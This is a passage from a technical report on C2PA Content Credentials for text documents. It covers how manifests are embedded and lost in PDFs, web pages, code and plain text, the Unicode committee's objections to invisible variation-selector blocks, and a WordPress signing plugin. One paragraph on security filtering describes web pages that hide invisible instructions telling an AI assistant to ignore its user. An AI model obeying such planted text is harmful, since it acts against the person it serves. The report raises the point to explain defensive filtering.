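The hashes cover the compressed data, so that software can check an encrypted e-book without the key. But if a program unpacks the archive and compresses the same text slightly differently, the bytes change and the check fails. Word processors generally write a new archive when they save, so saving a document could break its credential even if the user has undone every edit.

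A company that wants to use both Office's own digital signature and a C2PA manifest has to apply the Office signature first. The Office signature adds files to the archive, which would break an existing C2PA hash of the directory.

### PDF files

In a PDF, the manifest is an embedded file, much like an attachment, and the document's main index refers to it. PDF programs can save changes by adding them to the end of the file without altering the earlier bytes, so a PDF can contain several sets of manifests. The set in the latest update is the active one.

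A PDF signature is normally added after the manifest and covers it. The signature's bytes would otherwise break the C2PA hash, so the signer has to reserve space for them in advance and list that space as a second gap in what the hash covers. Adding a manifest to an already certified PDF is harder, because PDF certification has three levels of permission for later changes and only the loosest allows it. A law firm that certifies a contract first may be unable to add a credential afterwards.

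PDF also allows a manifest for part of a document. These manifests usually record where an image or a font came from, but a signer can also attach one to a piece of the text, such as a section. If a consultant wrote a report and had a model produce only the summary, a manifest on the summary would mark that part alone. The signing software would have to track where the model's text began and ended, which is easy when the software inserts the text itself and much harder after an hour of editing.

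An encrypted PDF's manifest stays readable, as it does in a locked e-book. Someone without the password can still learn which product made the file and when, if the manifest records those facts. This is harmless for most documents, but a company might not want outsiders to know that a confidential report came from an AI tool.

### Web pages

Version 2.4 gives HTML pages two forms. The first puts the manifest in the head of the page, the part that browsers read but don't display:

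```
<script type="application/c2pa">(manifest in Base64)</script>
```

Base64 is a way of writing binary data in ordinary characters, and makes it about a third longer. The second form only links to a manifest stored elsewhere:

```
<link rel="c2pa-manifest" href="/ferry.c2pa">
```

A page can have one of these but not both. If software finds more than one manifest, it reports an error.

The hash covers the page's stored bytes. According to the documentation of *c2pa_html*, a library for this method, writing the page out again invalidates the binding by design. The method therefore suits an archive of finished articles better than a busy news site, which often inserts advertisements, security codes or a reader's name each time it sends a page. The news publisher would have to sign every version it sends, or keep the varying parts out of the HTML and let a script fetch them after the page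 loads.

Chat products usually send a nearly empty page and then fill in the conversation with a script, so a hash of the HTML file would cover the empty page but not the answer. A provider that wanted readers to check the provenance of answers in its chat window would do better to use an output envelope, and to use the HTML methods only for pages that already contain the text when they arrive.

Saving a web page can also break its credential. Browsers often rewrite links when they save a complete copy with images, so the saved file no longer has the same bytes. Saving only the original HTML avoids this.

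### Source code and Markdown

For structured text, the signer puts a reference to the manifest in a comment, which programs ignore. The marker lines follow the pattern that PGP made familiar in signed e-mail. In a Python file, the form is:

```
# -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (reference) -----END C2PA MANIFEST-----
print("The ferry leaves at nine.")
```

The reference is either a web address or the manifest itself, encoded as text. Languages with other comment signs use the same block after their own sign, such as two slashes in JavaScript. Markdown takes an HTML comment:

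```
<!-- -----BEGIN C2PA MANIFEST----- (reference) -----END C2PA MANIFEST----- -->
```

Markdown files that start with front matter, a short block of settings such as title and date, can hold the reference there on separate lines. The reference normally goes at the top of a file, but it goes at the end if the first line must serve another purpose, as in scripts whose first line names the program that runs them.

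writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, another library, lists the HTML-style comment for XML files too. This is a mistake waiting to happen, because XML forbids two hyphens in a row inside a comment. A strict XML program would refuse to open the file.

The hash again covers raw bytes, which programmers' tools often change. Git, the most widely used program for sharing code, can convert line breaks when a Windows user downloads a project, and many teams run formatting tools that adjust spacing automatically. Either change would break the binding, even though the code works exactly as before. A team could keep its credentials by turning off line-break conversion and signing only after formatting, but few are likely to do this for every file.

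A comment is also easy to delete, and a programmer tidying up a file might well remove it without meaning to hide the file's origin.

### Embedding or linking

An embedded manifest stays with the file, so a reader can check it offline and can still read it if the signer's website has gone. The drawback is that a manifest with certificates and a time-stamp could plausibly take up 6,000 bytes. In Base64 it would be 8,000 characters long, nearly nine times the length of the ferry answer, compared with 45 characters for the link shown above.

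C2PA prefers the link for web pages, because embedding would make every visitor download a manifest that hardly anyone checks. A link doesn't make forgery easier, since a replacement manifest would still need a trusted signature and a hash that matches the page. But the link stops working if the publisher reorganises its site, and the short address above would fail as soon as someone saved the page to a laptop. Whoever runs the server can also see when someone checks a page's linked manifest. Embedding is better for documents that people will share and keep.

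Signers can also keep manifests in a searchable repository. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends this for formats that can't hold a manifest. It gives text and XML as examples, but newer versions of the standard provide a place for a manifest in both.

### What happens when people use the file

A credential in a document survives only some of the things that people do with it:

| What someone does | What usually happens |
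|---|---|
| Sends, copies, renames or stores the file unchanged | The credential stays valid |
| Edits it in software that supports C2PA | The software adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as history |
| Edits it in other software | The check fails, or the manifest disappears |
| Exports, converts or prints it to PDF | The new file has no credential |

After someone edits a file in software that supports Content Credentials, only the newest manifest has a hash that matches the file. The older manifests show what earlier signers recorded, but nobody can compare them with text that has since changed. A later signer can also remove some earlier assertions, for example to protect someone's privacy, as long as the new claim declares the removal.

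Software that doesn't support C2PA may leave the manifest in a file it edits. Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* explains that any change made with such a tool counts as tampering, so the check fails. A colleague who corrects one comma in a signed report could therefore make it look forged. A report with no credential would cause less alarm, even though it gives the reader less information.

A file can keep its provenance history when it is converted. The standard has an action for recording a conversion, which a supporting converter could use when it signs the new version. Printing to PDF doesn't include this step because the printing software receives only the pages, not the file they came from. OpenAI advises people to check the original exported PDF and to avoid converting it or taking screenshots.

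### Which AI products sign documents

As of December 2026, the companies' own pages confirm only one case of credentials on text documents. OpenAI attaches them to PDFs exported from its supported tools, but it doesn't list those tools. Its table of supported formats doesn't include Word. Text outside a file gets no credential, only a watermark for some users.

Anthropic adds credentials when Claude creates a file of a supported type. Its article on marking gives PNG and JPEG as examples and doesn't mention Word or PDF, although Claude can produce both. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*, written when Anthropic announced the policy in August 2026, listed only image formats. Anthropic may now add credentials to documents too, but a user would need to check a file to be sure.

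Microsoft would be well placed to sign Word documents, since it makes both Word and the AI assistant inside it. Microsoft 365 adds information about AI use to the metadata of images, video and audio generated or altered with its tools, even when visible watermarks are off, but Microsoft's description of this feature doesn't include documents. Google Cloud signs images and videos from a list of models. The list also includes music models, but none mainly for writing text.

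The order makes commercial sense because fake photographs caused alarm earlier than fake reports did, and image files had a place for a manifest from the start. An AI company also controls a picture until the user downloads it, whereas users copy and paste much of its text. The software for the newest text methods is still immature. For example, *c2pa_html* can insert a manifest and check the page's hash, but it can't check the signature or fetch a linked manifest.

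Readers can already check the PDFs on OpenAI's public checking page. According to OpenAI's help centre, its API accepts them too, although the developer guide still lists only images and audio.

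## Why copying text removes the mark

When someone copies a paragraph from a chat window into a report, the computer transfers the selected words rather than a file, using a temporary store called the clipboard. The provider's signature isn't part of the selection, so it doesn't reach the report, even if the person isn't trying to hide where the text came from.

### What the clipboard holds

W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, describes how browsers and web pages use the clipboard. Copying from a web page into another program works roughly like this:

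1. The user selects some words and presses the copy keys.
2. The browser alerts the page's scripts, and a script can put its own content on the clipboard in place of the selection.
3. If no script does so, the browser puts the selection there itself, normally in two versions. One is plain text and the other is HTML, which keeps the formatting.
4. The user pastes into the other program.
5. That program inserts whichever version suits it best.

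The clipboard can hold several versions of the same copied content. In W3C's example, a user copies spreadsheet cells, and the clipboard holds them as a picture, an HTML table and plain text. A photo editor can then paste the picture, and a text editor can paste the plain text.

Microsoft's *Clipboard Formats* says a Windows program should list its most detailed version of the copied text first. The receiving program typically takes the first version it recognises. A word processor can add a private version that preserves all its formatting. Another window of the same word processor will use that version, but a program that doesn't recognise it will fall back on something simpler, often plain text.

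Copied text usually doesn't include the provider's signature. Plain text is only a sequence of characters. The API sends the output envelope as structured data, and the chat product displays only the answer from it. The signed record may still be in the product's memory, but the browser copies what is on the page.

A web page can contain a C2PA manifest, but the manifest is in the page's head, outside the text a reader selects. Microsoft's *HTML Clipboard Format* explains that the HTML version of copied text holds the selected fragment and the tags around it, inside a page that can be much smaller than the original. Copying the head as well would not solve the problem, because the embedded form of the manifest is a script element. Chrome for Developers' *Web custom formats for the Async Clipboard API* notes that browsers typically remove these from HTML that a page writes to the clipboard.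 Even if the manifest survived, its hash covers the whole page, so it wouldn't match one paragraph.

Word and PDF files have the same limitation, since selecting a sentence doesn't select the manifest stored in the file. C2PA's method for plain text is the exception. It uses invisible characters so that the metadata can stay with the text when it is copied and pasted, according to the Unicode Consortium.

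### Six paths for one answer

Suppose the 900-byte ferry answer contains one bold phrase. The model writes in Markdown, which marks bold type with two asterisks on each side. The provider signs the text with the asterisks, but the chat window shows only the bold type, so someone who selects the answer with a mouse and copies it gets 896 bytes of plain text. On Windows, each of the four line breaks then grows by one byte, which brings the total back to 900. The copy is now as long as the original, but its hash doesn't match the signed one. Canonicalisation can undo the change to the line breaks, but it can't restore the asterisks because the plain text doesn't show where they were.

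Many chat products also have a copy button, which may copy the original Markdown, including its asterisks. A later check has the best chance of working on text copied this way.

All six paths below leave the provider's record behind. The last column covers the case where someone still has the record from another source, such as the provider's log, and tries to match it to the copy.

| Where the answer goes | What usually stays | What usually changes | Would the signed hash match? |
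|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor | Words, bold type, paragraphs | Asterisks disappear; blank lines may become paragraph spacing; later edits may make the apostrophe curly | Not without rebuilding the Markdown |
| E-mail | Words; bold type in a formatted message | Long lines may break in new places; replies may add a mark to every line | Rarely |
| Plain-text editor | All the characters on the clipboard | Bold type disappears; line breaks may change form | Yes, if the user copied the Markdown and the checker allows for line breaks |
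| Web publishing system | Words and most formatting | Markdown becomes HTML; the apostrophe may turn curly; some spaces may become non-breaking | Rarely |
| Screenshot, then character recognition | Nearly all the words | Bold type and paragraph breaks may disappear; some characters may be wrong | Rarely |
| Retyping | The words, if the typist is careful | Spacing, punctuation and spelling | Only by luck |

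A word processor normally pastes the HTML version. Microsoft Word changes straight quotation marks to curly ones as someone types, but usually doesn't change pasted ones. The apostrophe in the ferry answer could therefore stay straight until a colleague retypes that word. Word also stores each paragraph as a separate element, so the blank lines between paragraphs may not be stored as characters. A checker would have to restore the text to the form the provider signed before hashing it.

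A mail program may wrap the lines of a plain-text e-mail at about 72 characters. Each of the answer's three paragraphs is about 300 characters long, so each would become five lines, and 12 spaces in total would become line breaks. A canonical form that only makes line breaks uniform doesn't restore those spaces. The mail server will probably add a DKIM signature, but that signature authenticates the user's mail domain and contains no information about the model.

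Pasting into a plain-text editor changes the text the least. Windows holds plain text in an encoding that uses two bytes for each character in the answer, so the answer takes up about 1,800 bytes on the clipboard. The editor converts it back when it saves the file in UTF-8, the usual encoding, and the hash stays the same.

Web publishing systems often tidy text automatically. WordPress, for example, turns straight quotation marks into curly ones by default when it displays an article. The pasted text contains no record that AI was used, so even if the publisher signs the finished page, its Content Credential will record the use of AI only if someone enters that information in the publishing software.

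A screenshot contains only an image of the words, so recognition software has to work out the characters from their shapes. If it gets 99.9% of characters right and its errors are independent, it will reproduce a 900-character passage without error only about 41% of the time. It may also add a line break wherever the chat window wrapped the text.

Retyping transfers no data from the chat window to the new document, so the signed metadata is lost. Even if the typist makes no mistakes, a phone keyboard may change a straight apostrophe to a curly one, so the new text may not match the original exactly. A text watermark could still survive retyping.

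### Ordinary edits and exact hashes

People who use someone else's text usually change it to fit. A newspaper might change "nine" to "9am" to follow its style guide, a colleague might cut a paragraph, and a student might copy two sentences into an essay. Each of these normal uses produces text that doesn't match the signed hash.

Users can also miss part of the text when they select it. In an example from Microsoft's guide to the HTML format, a user dragging the mouse across a list stops one letter early, so "Copy" reaches the clipboard as "Cop". That small mistake would be enough to stop the text from matching its hash.

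A looser canonical form could allow for the curly apostrophe but not the newspaper's "9am". A hash tree could allow for the missing paragraph but not a single changed word.

Editors surely far outnumber forgers, so if a tool displayed "altered" in red letters after every failed match, most of the people it flagged would only have edited the text.

### How images and video differ

Images and video lose their metadata too. A screenshot of a signed picture is a new file without the manifest, and many websites re-encode uploads and drop the metadata. Metadata is also easy to remove on purpose. acroll, in *How we watermark things*, mentions tools that delete the camera data from a photograph. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, cites an estimate that people shared 3.2 billion images and 720,000 hours of video online every day in 2020, and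 adds that they often copied and altered this material as it spread.

Copying an image can also remove its signed metadata. According to MDN's *ClipboardItem*, a reference page for web developers, PNG is the only image format that browsers must support on the clipboard, so a signed JPEG may be pasted as a new PNG. W3C lets browsers re-encode images that websites put on the clipboard, to protect other programs from malicious files, but warns that this can lose metadata.

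Unlike a passage of text, a picture is often shared as a whole file. When people save it, attach it to a message or put it in a shared folder, the manifest stays with it unless a service on the way removes it. Copying can also preserve the file. When a user chooses "Copy Image" in Safari, the browser puts the image's file content on the clipboard as well as its web address (Dubost, 2025). Browsers have no comparable command for a paragraph. Forwarding an entire signed PDF protects text in the same way, but people who want one paragraph seldom send the whole document.

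Text also has much less room for a watermark than an image. A one-megapixel colour image with 24 bits per pixel has 24 million bits before compression. The 900-byte answer has 7,200, about 3,300 times fewer. A 64-byte signature is 512 bits long, so it would need one bit for roughly every 2,000 pixels of the image, but one in every 14 bits of the text.

Small changes to the bits of an image are also harder to notice than changes to the bits of text. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and nobody will notice if the red in one pixel drops from 237 to 236. In plain text, almost every bit affects which character the reader sees. Flipping the lowest bit of the character "9" turns it into "8", which could change a departure time from 9:00 to 8:00.

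These raw figures exaggerate how much an image can carry in practice. Compression discards many of the tiny colour differences, so a watermark meant to survive it has to spread each bit over many pixels and can hold far fewer bits. Often it needs only a short identifier. Young and colleagues explain that a decoder can extract such an identifier even after someone has altered the image, and that the identifier can lead back to a lost manifest. Video watermarks can also survive when someone films the screen with a camera. Fernandez describes cinema watermarks that can trace an illegal recording to a particular theatre, and even to the seat and the time.

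Text is hard to watermark for much the same reason as an image made only of black and white pixels. Such an image has no slightly different shades to use for a mark, and Young and colleagues report a lack of robust watermarking techniques for images of this kind. Text watermarks have to use the choice of words instead, and Young and colleagues warn that paraphrasing can defeat all of them.

### Adding a source line to copied text

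Publishers wanted copied text to carry its source long before AI companies did. Tynt, the best-known early example, gave publishers a free script for their web pages. The Next Web (2009) found it on the Daily Mail's site. When a reader copied a passage, the script added a line to the clipboard that began "Read more" and linked to the article. The link ended in a tracking code. According to OSNews, the New Yorker's site added the line only when readers copied eight or more words.

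The line was ordinary text at the end of the passage, so anyone could delete it. Gruber (2010) doubted that many people would keep it, since the person who copies a passage already knows where it came from. Nieman Lab reported that the links brought modest traffic by all accounts. Its writer was more impressed by the data publishers received, which showed which passages readers copied most and how often they highlighted text without copying it. Publishers could benefit from this data even if everybody deleted the link. An AI provider could collect the same data about its answers, but tracking what people copy from a private conversation is more intrusive than tracking what they copy from a newspaper.

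A chat product could easily add "Written with AI" in the same way, and China already requires providers to put a visible label in the files that their copy and export functions produce. Such a line would inform recipients if the user left it in. However, even a user who does not intend to deceive anyone has a good reason to remove it from the middle of a business letter.

Some developers object to any such addition. Drake (2021) proposed that browsers be unable to put anything on the clipboard that the user hasn't chosen to copy. W3C acknowledges in its draft that scripts can annoy and confuse people by changing what they copy, but does not try to prevent it. text/plain's *Attack Techniques* (2024) describes how criminals use websites to silently put a harmful command on the clipboard and then persuade the visitor to paste it into a powerful part of Windows. Browser makers therefore have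 good reason to be wary of giving scripts more control over the clipboard, even for a worthy purpose.

### Carrying the source beside the text

The receiving program can also add the source. Microsoft's note-taking program OneNote can insert a link to the original page under text pasted from the web. The user can delete the link or switch the feature off. OneNote can do this because browsers may supply the page's address along with the copied HTML. Internet Explorer included the address so that links in the copied text would still work, according to an older edition of Microsoft's *HTML Clipboard Format*.

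The address that accompanies copied text is easy to read and easy to fake. Microsoft (2014) published a short program that finds it, and warned that careless code could mistake a false address inside the copied passage for the real one. Code that checks the right place avoids that error, but the address there is also unsigned. W3C TAG's *Delayed Clipboard Rendering* (2024) notes that a website can put any content on the clipboard.

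Browsers also record the source address in separate clipboard formats, mainly for security software. Internet Explorer gained one in 2011, and Chromium (the basis of Chrome and Edge) and Firefox each have their own. Because the names differ, Goulikar (2025) proposed a single standard format. According to minutes posted by Wilm (2025), the proposal had general support from Firefox, but there was no clear information about Safari. At the next call with public minutes, in February 2026, one participant asked whether this belonged in a standard at all, and the proposers still had a draft to write (Wilm, 2026). W3C's draft of June 2026 doesn't define such a format.

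A standard source address would be only a weak sign of AI use. It would show that the words came from a chat product's page, but the user's own messages are on that page too. Web-based word processors might not be able to read the address. The format is for programs such as security tools, and web pages wouldn't have access to it, according to tanu18 (2025), a supporter of the proposal. A program that ignored the format would paste the text as it does today.

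Sobieski (2026) has suggested something closer to a provenance mark, a clipboard package that would hold both the copied text and a reference to its source. For a passage from a book, the reference would be a bibliographic entry that a word processor could add to the user's document. For a model's answer, it would label the text as AI-generated, so that co-authors could later disclose which parts of their document came from a model. This would suit the way people write with AI much better than one label for a whole file. In Sobieski's example the label is unsigned, though e-mail already has a similar two-part format for a message and its signature. Sobieski offered these as ideas for discussion, and none would work unless the receiving program supported the new format.

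A chat product could try something similar without waiting for a standard. Chrome and Edge have let web pages put custom data on the clipboard since August 2022, so the page could add the signed envelope as a third version beside the plain text and the HTML. Users seldom select a whole answer, so the page would also need to supply the full text or the extra hashes from a hash tree. However, Web Platform DX's *Custom formats for clipboard items*, a guide to browser features, put the use of custom formats at about one page load in 100,000 and listed no support in Firefox or Safari as of May 2025. Dubost (2024) requested Safari support in *Support Custom Web Format in Clipboard APIs*, and the request was still open in March 2026.

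W3C also warns developers not to assume that other programs will be able to use custom formats. These formats work best when one company controls both ends, for example when an editor copies its own content from one document to another. Google and Microsoft each make an AI assistant and a word processor, so either company could pass a signed record from its assistant to its word processor without another company's cooperation. The word processor would then have to keep the record with the right paragraph, and the company would have to decide what to show after the user changed a sentence.

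## Carrying a signed manifest inside plain text

Plain text, which the C2PA standard calls "unstructured", has no header, comment or hidden folder that could hold a manifest. C2PA's method encodes the manifest in invisible characters after the last visible word, so anyone who copies the whole text also copies the manifest.

### Writing bytes as invisible characters

Unicode has 256 numbered variation selectors, which are invisible characters that choose between forms of the character before them. After a double exclamation mark, for example, one selector asks for a plain black sign and another for a coloured emoji. A byte also has 256 possible values, so C2PA gives each value its own selector. The selectors come in two ranges, one of 16 and one of 240, and the rule has two parts to match:

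```
byte 0 to 15:      U+FE00  + byte
byte 16 to 255:    U+E0100 + (byte - 16)
```

The byte 0x43, for example, is 67 in decimal. Subtracting 16 leaves 51, or 0x33 in hexadecimal, so the selector is U+E0133. Software that reads the text reverses the calculation to recover the byte.

The invisible block starts with a marker character, U+FEFF, which has no width. A short header follows, and then the manifest itself. In Encypher's library, the header opens with the letters C2PATXT and a zero byte, so 0x43, the letter C, is the first byte that a signer writes this way. The header also contains a version number and the manifest's length. Some of its bytes look like this:

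| Byte | What it stands for | Selector | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | C | U+E0133 | 4 |
| 32 | 2 | U+E0122 | 4 |
| 50 | P | U+E0140 | 4 |
| 41 | A | U+E0131 | 4 |
| 00 | End of the label | U+FE00 | 3 |
| 01 | Version 1 | U+FE01 | 3 |

The reader's software looks for the marker, decodes the selectors after it and checks that they spell the label. It then reads the length and decodes that many more selectors. The result is an ordinary manifest, like one from a PDF.

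### What the hash covers

According to the library documentation on Docs.rs, the software compares the text with the manifest by removing the invisible block, converting the remaining text to Unicode NFC and hashing it. A "café" whose accent has become a separate character therefore still passes.

NFC doesn't change line breaks, though, and the documentation mentions no other clean-up. If a Windows program converts the line breaks in the ferry answer, the hash no longer matches, even though the visible text is the same. A browser-based checker might not detect the change, because text boxes on web pages convert line breaks back to the short form, but a program that reads the saved file would report a broken credential.

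The manifest has to record the block's length in bytes, but that length depends on the manifest's contents, because a byte below 16 becomes a three-byte selector and any other byte becomes a four-byte one. A 64-byte signature contains about four bytes below 16 on average, but the signer can't know the exact number before signing. The specification includes a padding step, which presumably lets the signer bring the block to a length fixed in advance.

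According to the documentation on Docs.rs, the C2PA specification allows the method only where no other embedding method is feasible, which excludes source code and web pages because they have methods of their own. Encypher's library has a recommended method for each type of file but lets developers use any of the three on any UTF-8 text.

### The size of the block

Encoding the manifest in invisible characters makes it larger. The 16 selectors in the first range take three bytes each in UTF-8, and the other 240 take four. If the manifest's byte values are evenly spread, the average is (16 × 3 + 240 × 4) / 256, or about 3.94 bytes for each byte of the manifest. Real manifests aren't perfectly even, but the average is always between three and four.

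A 5,000-byte manifest would therefore add about 19,700 bytes to the 900-byte ferry answer. The marker and header would add roughly 50 more, bringing the whole text to about 23 times its original size. In Base64, the same manifest would take 6,668 visible characters, or about a third as many bytes.

The 5,000-byte figure is an assumption. C2PA (2026) illustrates its general hashing rule with a 4,213-byte manifest, which would become about 16,600 bytes of selectors, but that size is an example, not a measurement. A manifest with a long certificate chain or a history of earlier edits would be larger.

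Web servers usually compress pages before sending them, which removes much of the overhead because every four-byte selector starts with the same two bytes. Compression doesn't help with character limits. A comment box that accepts 5,000 characters would reject the ferry answer if it counted invisible characters, because the answer has 900 visible characters but more than 5,900 in total.

### What happens when people use the text

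The method works best when someone copies a complete answer, pastes it into an empty document and changes nothing. Other ordinary uses give worse results:

| What someone does with the ferry answer | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| Copies all of it into an empty file | A valid manifest, if the invisible characters and line breaks survive |
| Copies only the first paragraph | No manifest |
| Copies only the last paragraph, including its end | A manifest that doesn't match the text |
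| Changes "nine" to "9am" | A manifest that doesn't match the text |
| Pastes all of it into a letter | A manifest that doesn't match the text |
| Joins it to another marked answer | Two blocks, which is an error |
| Pastes it into a program that deletes invisible characters | No manifest |

Someone who accurately quotes only the opening paragraph thus has unmarked text, while someone who accurately quotes only the last paragraph has text that appears altered. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) advises people to treat content with missing or invalid credentials cautiously, which would put both quotations under suspicion.

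The letter is probably the most common case. The hash covers everything except the block, so the greeting and anything else the user wrote change it. A more lenient checker could still verify the original passage, because the manifest records where the block originally started. If the recorded position is byte 900, the checker could hash only the 900 bytes before the block and report that this passage is genuine. It would have to show clearly where the passage begins, or readers might think the signature covered the whole letter. PGP has long had the same problem, even though its marker lines are visible and these are not.

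A provider can't solve the first-paragraph problem by putting a block after every paragraph, because Encypher's validation tool reports an error when it finds more than one block. Three blocks of the assumed size would also add about 59,000 bytes.

Damage to the block itself is harder to diagnose. If a program cuts off the end, the length in the header no longer matches the data, and Encypher's tool has an error code for that. If a program changes a few selectors, the software may decode the wrong bytes and report a bad signature, which looks like tampering. The library on Docs.rs offers an optional checksum to catch such damage before decoding, but the checksum is not part of the standard.

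Whether the block survives depends on the programs that handle the text. Encypher says the characters survive copy and paste. Its chief executive also claims to have solved the problem of carrying text provenance through content delivery networks, the services that store and forward web pages. That claim appears in *feat*, a proposed addition to WordPress's AI plugin that the executive wrote as erik-sv (2026). Both are a vendor's statements about its own product, and neither comes with a list of programs, versions or test dates. The proposed WordPress feature has 192 automated tests, but they check the plugin's own code, not what a mail program or word processor does with the text it produces.

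Removing the characters takes little skill. *Unicode Steganography* (Thompson, 2021) gives a single line of Python that keeps only printable ASCII characters. It would delete the whole block, along with every accented letter and curly quotation mark. Screenshots and retyping also remove the block.

### The dispute with Unicode

The Unicode Technical Committee, which maintains the Unicode standard, learned of the method only after C2PA had published it. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026), a background paper for the committee's January 2026 meeting, argues that C2PA uses valid characters in a way that does not conform to the standard. A variation selector is supposed to follow a character and change its form, but C2PA's block contains thousands of selectors in a row that change nothing.

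C2PA chose these characters because they are invisible by design and valid Unicode, so programs can still treat the text as plain text. It recommends putting them where they do little harm. Constable and Hadley accept that the design is unlikely to interfere with searching or with text shaping, the process that fits letters together in scripts such as Arabic. They suspect that the EU's upcoming requirement to mark AI output, which explicitly mentions text, made the matter urgent.

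The committee had already considered a simpler idea, a 2025 proposal for two new control characters that would mark plain text as involving AI. It broadly agreed with its script experts that such information is markup and belongs at a higher level than the characters. The experts also warned that control characters can break searching and shaping, and noted that Unicode had deprecated or abandoned several similar attempts, including invisible tags for the language of a text. The committee asked for a public explanation of why invisible characters are a poor way to exchange metadata.

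Two control characters would have taken a few bytes instead of 20,000, but they would have carried no signature, so anyone could have added them to a rival's article. C2PA's method avoids that weakness, and doing so accounts for most of its size. Constable and Hadley recognise that the committee's objections to the 2025 proposal would not have adequately answered C2PA.

They have the better case on the letter of the standard, which makes the rules for variation selectors binding. But they also note that the section containing those rules never mentions conformance, and the committee later tried to clarify the wording. C2PA's designers could reasonably have thought the standard allowed what they did.

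At the January meeting, the committee discussed the method's fragility and security as well as its conformance. The Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186* (2026) also record the view that text with embedded metadata is inherently structured data, so text carrying a manifest would not be plain text. The committee recommended a formal liaison with C2PA and assigned someone to clarify which uses of variation selectors don't conform.

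A draft of the new rules followed in March. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, 2026) defined a variation sequence as exactly two characters, a base and one selector. It classed a selector anywhere else as "misplaced" and proposed that software display it as a missing glyph, usually an empty box. This would defeat C2PA's method of hiding a manifest, because every selector in the block would be misplaced. Even the first has no valid base, since the marker U+FEFF is a formatting character. The ferry answer would end in more than 5,000 boxes.

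The committee adopted a revised version in April that includes the formal definitions and new guidance on the abuse of invisible characters. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 187* (2026), Scherer explained that the working group had not agreed on stronger and broader drafts because they raised many difficult edge cases. Davis wanted a stronger recommendation to make misplaced selectors visible, which suggests that the adopted text contains a milder one. Constable replied that the dispute had started with metadata, and that the security of invisible characters was an important but separate and more complicated question.

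The new rules were for Unicode 18.0, which was planned for release on September 15, 2026, according to the Unicode Consortium's *Editorial Working Group Report and Recommendations for UTC #186 Meeting* (2026). In *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0*, the Consortium describes revised text on variation sequences and concedes that the earlier wording was not completely clear.

Unicode cannot stop C2PA, but it can influence what happens to the block because Adobe, Apple, Google and Microsoft vote regularly in its committee and make much of the software that displays text. Adobe, Google and Microsoft also help run C2PA, which relies on software ignoring these characters, although Unicode now discourages software from ignoring them.

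### Why security tools remove invisible characters

Attackers use invisible characters for the same reason C2PA does, which is that they can carry data without changing how the text looks. In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on GlassWorm, malicious software that spread through add-ons for code editors. Its makers had written part of the harmful code in variation selectors, so anyone reviewing the file saw what looked like blank space. A small piece of visible code turned the selectors back into instructions and ran them.

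The same trick works on language models. A web page can contain invisible instructions for an AI assistant to ignore its user and do something else, and the user can't see them. Freytag and colleagues cite this kind of attack and spoofing as reasons to make misplaced characters visible.

A company that wants to protect its staff can delete every variation selector from incoming text, but this would also change some emoji and some Chinese and Japanese characters, including forms that people use in their names. A more careful filter would keep a single selector after a character that Unicode lists as having variants and delete all others. This would leave legitimate text unchanged and remove the whole C2PA block.

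The filter could instead make an exception for blocks that start with C2PA's label, C2PATXT. Because an attacker can write that label too, the filter would also have to decode the manifest and check that its signature is valid and comes from a trusted signer. Even a valid manifest can contain text that a user supplied, such as a title, so it would be safest for the filter to read the provenance and pass on only the visible text. The recipient's software would then have to store the manifest somewhere else.

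Privacy is another reason to remove the characters. Thompson first worked on hidden text because a former employer wanted to track users who copied material from its site to other sites. A C2PA manifest normally identifies software, not people, but someone who pastes a marked answer into an e-mail could unknowingly reveal which model produced it, and perhaps when. A provider that uses this method should tell its users and offer a way to copy the text without the block.

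### When a language model reads the block

Ordinary English averages several characters per token, but a single variation selector may take several tokens because selectors are rare in the text developers use to build token lists. At four bytes per token, the ferry answer is about 225 tokens long. Its block could add up to 19,700 more if every byte became a separate token.

A WordPress developer, dkotter, encountered this while reviewing erik-sv's proposed feature, which added the block to the stored text of each post. When dkotter later tested other AI functions on the same site, the input for each request rose from about 800 tokens to about 90,000. The site's owner would have paid for all those tokens, and a model with a small context window might have had no room left for the post.

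The token count also gives a rough idea of the block's size. Byte-level tokenizers never produce more tokens than there are bytes, so 89,000 extra tokens mean at least 89,000 bytes of invisible text, or about 22,600 bytes of manifest data. That is more than four times the 5,000 bytes assumed above, but it may not be the size of one manifest. An early version of the feature could sign the same edit twice, so the post may have contained several blocks, and the request may have included the post more than once.

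In response, erik-sv moved the signed copy to a separate field in the database. The plugin now adds the block only when WordPress displays the post, so other plugins that read the stored text don't receive it. The plugin also has to switch off WordPress's automatic paragraph formatting for signed posts, because the formatting would change the bytes. This solves the problem inside WordPress, but an AI assistant that reads the published page still receives the block unless its software removes it.

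An AI provider could do the same with text that users paste into a chat. Its software could check the manifest, then delete the block and pass only the visible words to the model. The user would still benefit from the signature, and the block would use no tokens.

### Adoption in 2026

Few products appear to use the method so far. C2PA reported that 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme by May 14, 2026, but didn't break the figure down by content type. Its July 2026 deployment guidance, which describes version 2.4 as current, lists images, video, audio, PDFs and Office files among the supported formats, but not plain text. OpenAI and Anthropic chose watermarks in the wording instead.

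Developers can try the method with free libraries. Encypher's library only embeds the manifest, so developers must first create one with C2PA's usual tools, such as c2pa-rs, or with Encypher's paid service. The library on Docs.rs is similarly limited and doesn't check signatures or certificates.

The WordPress proposal would matter far more, because WordPress runs a large share of the world's websites. The plugin would sign each post when the author publishes or updates it. By default it would use a key it generates itself, which C2PA's trust list doesn't cover. A site could also pay for a signing service or obtain its own certificate, though one maintainer, jeffpaul, thought most sites would never obtain their own. The signature would show who published a post and would mention AI only if someone recorded its use. A separate addition suggested by erik-sv would record AI use for text written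 with WordPress's own AI functions.

The first review also found that the plugin never checked the signature. It reported a post as verified if the post's hash appeared anywhere in the manifest, so a forger could have gotten the green badge without a key. A later version checks the signature. The reviewers asked erik-sv to split the thousands of lines of code into smaller pieces, but erik-sv advised against it because the parts depend on one another. In April 2026 the maintainers postponed the feature to version 1.0.0 of the plugin, and on May 18 they moved it to "Future Release", with no date.

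## Recovering the origin of text that has lost its mark

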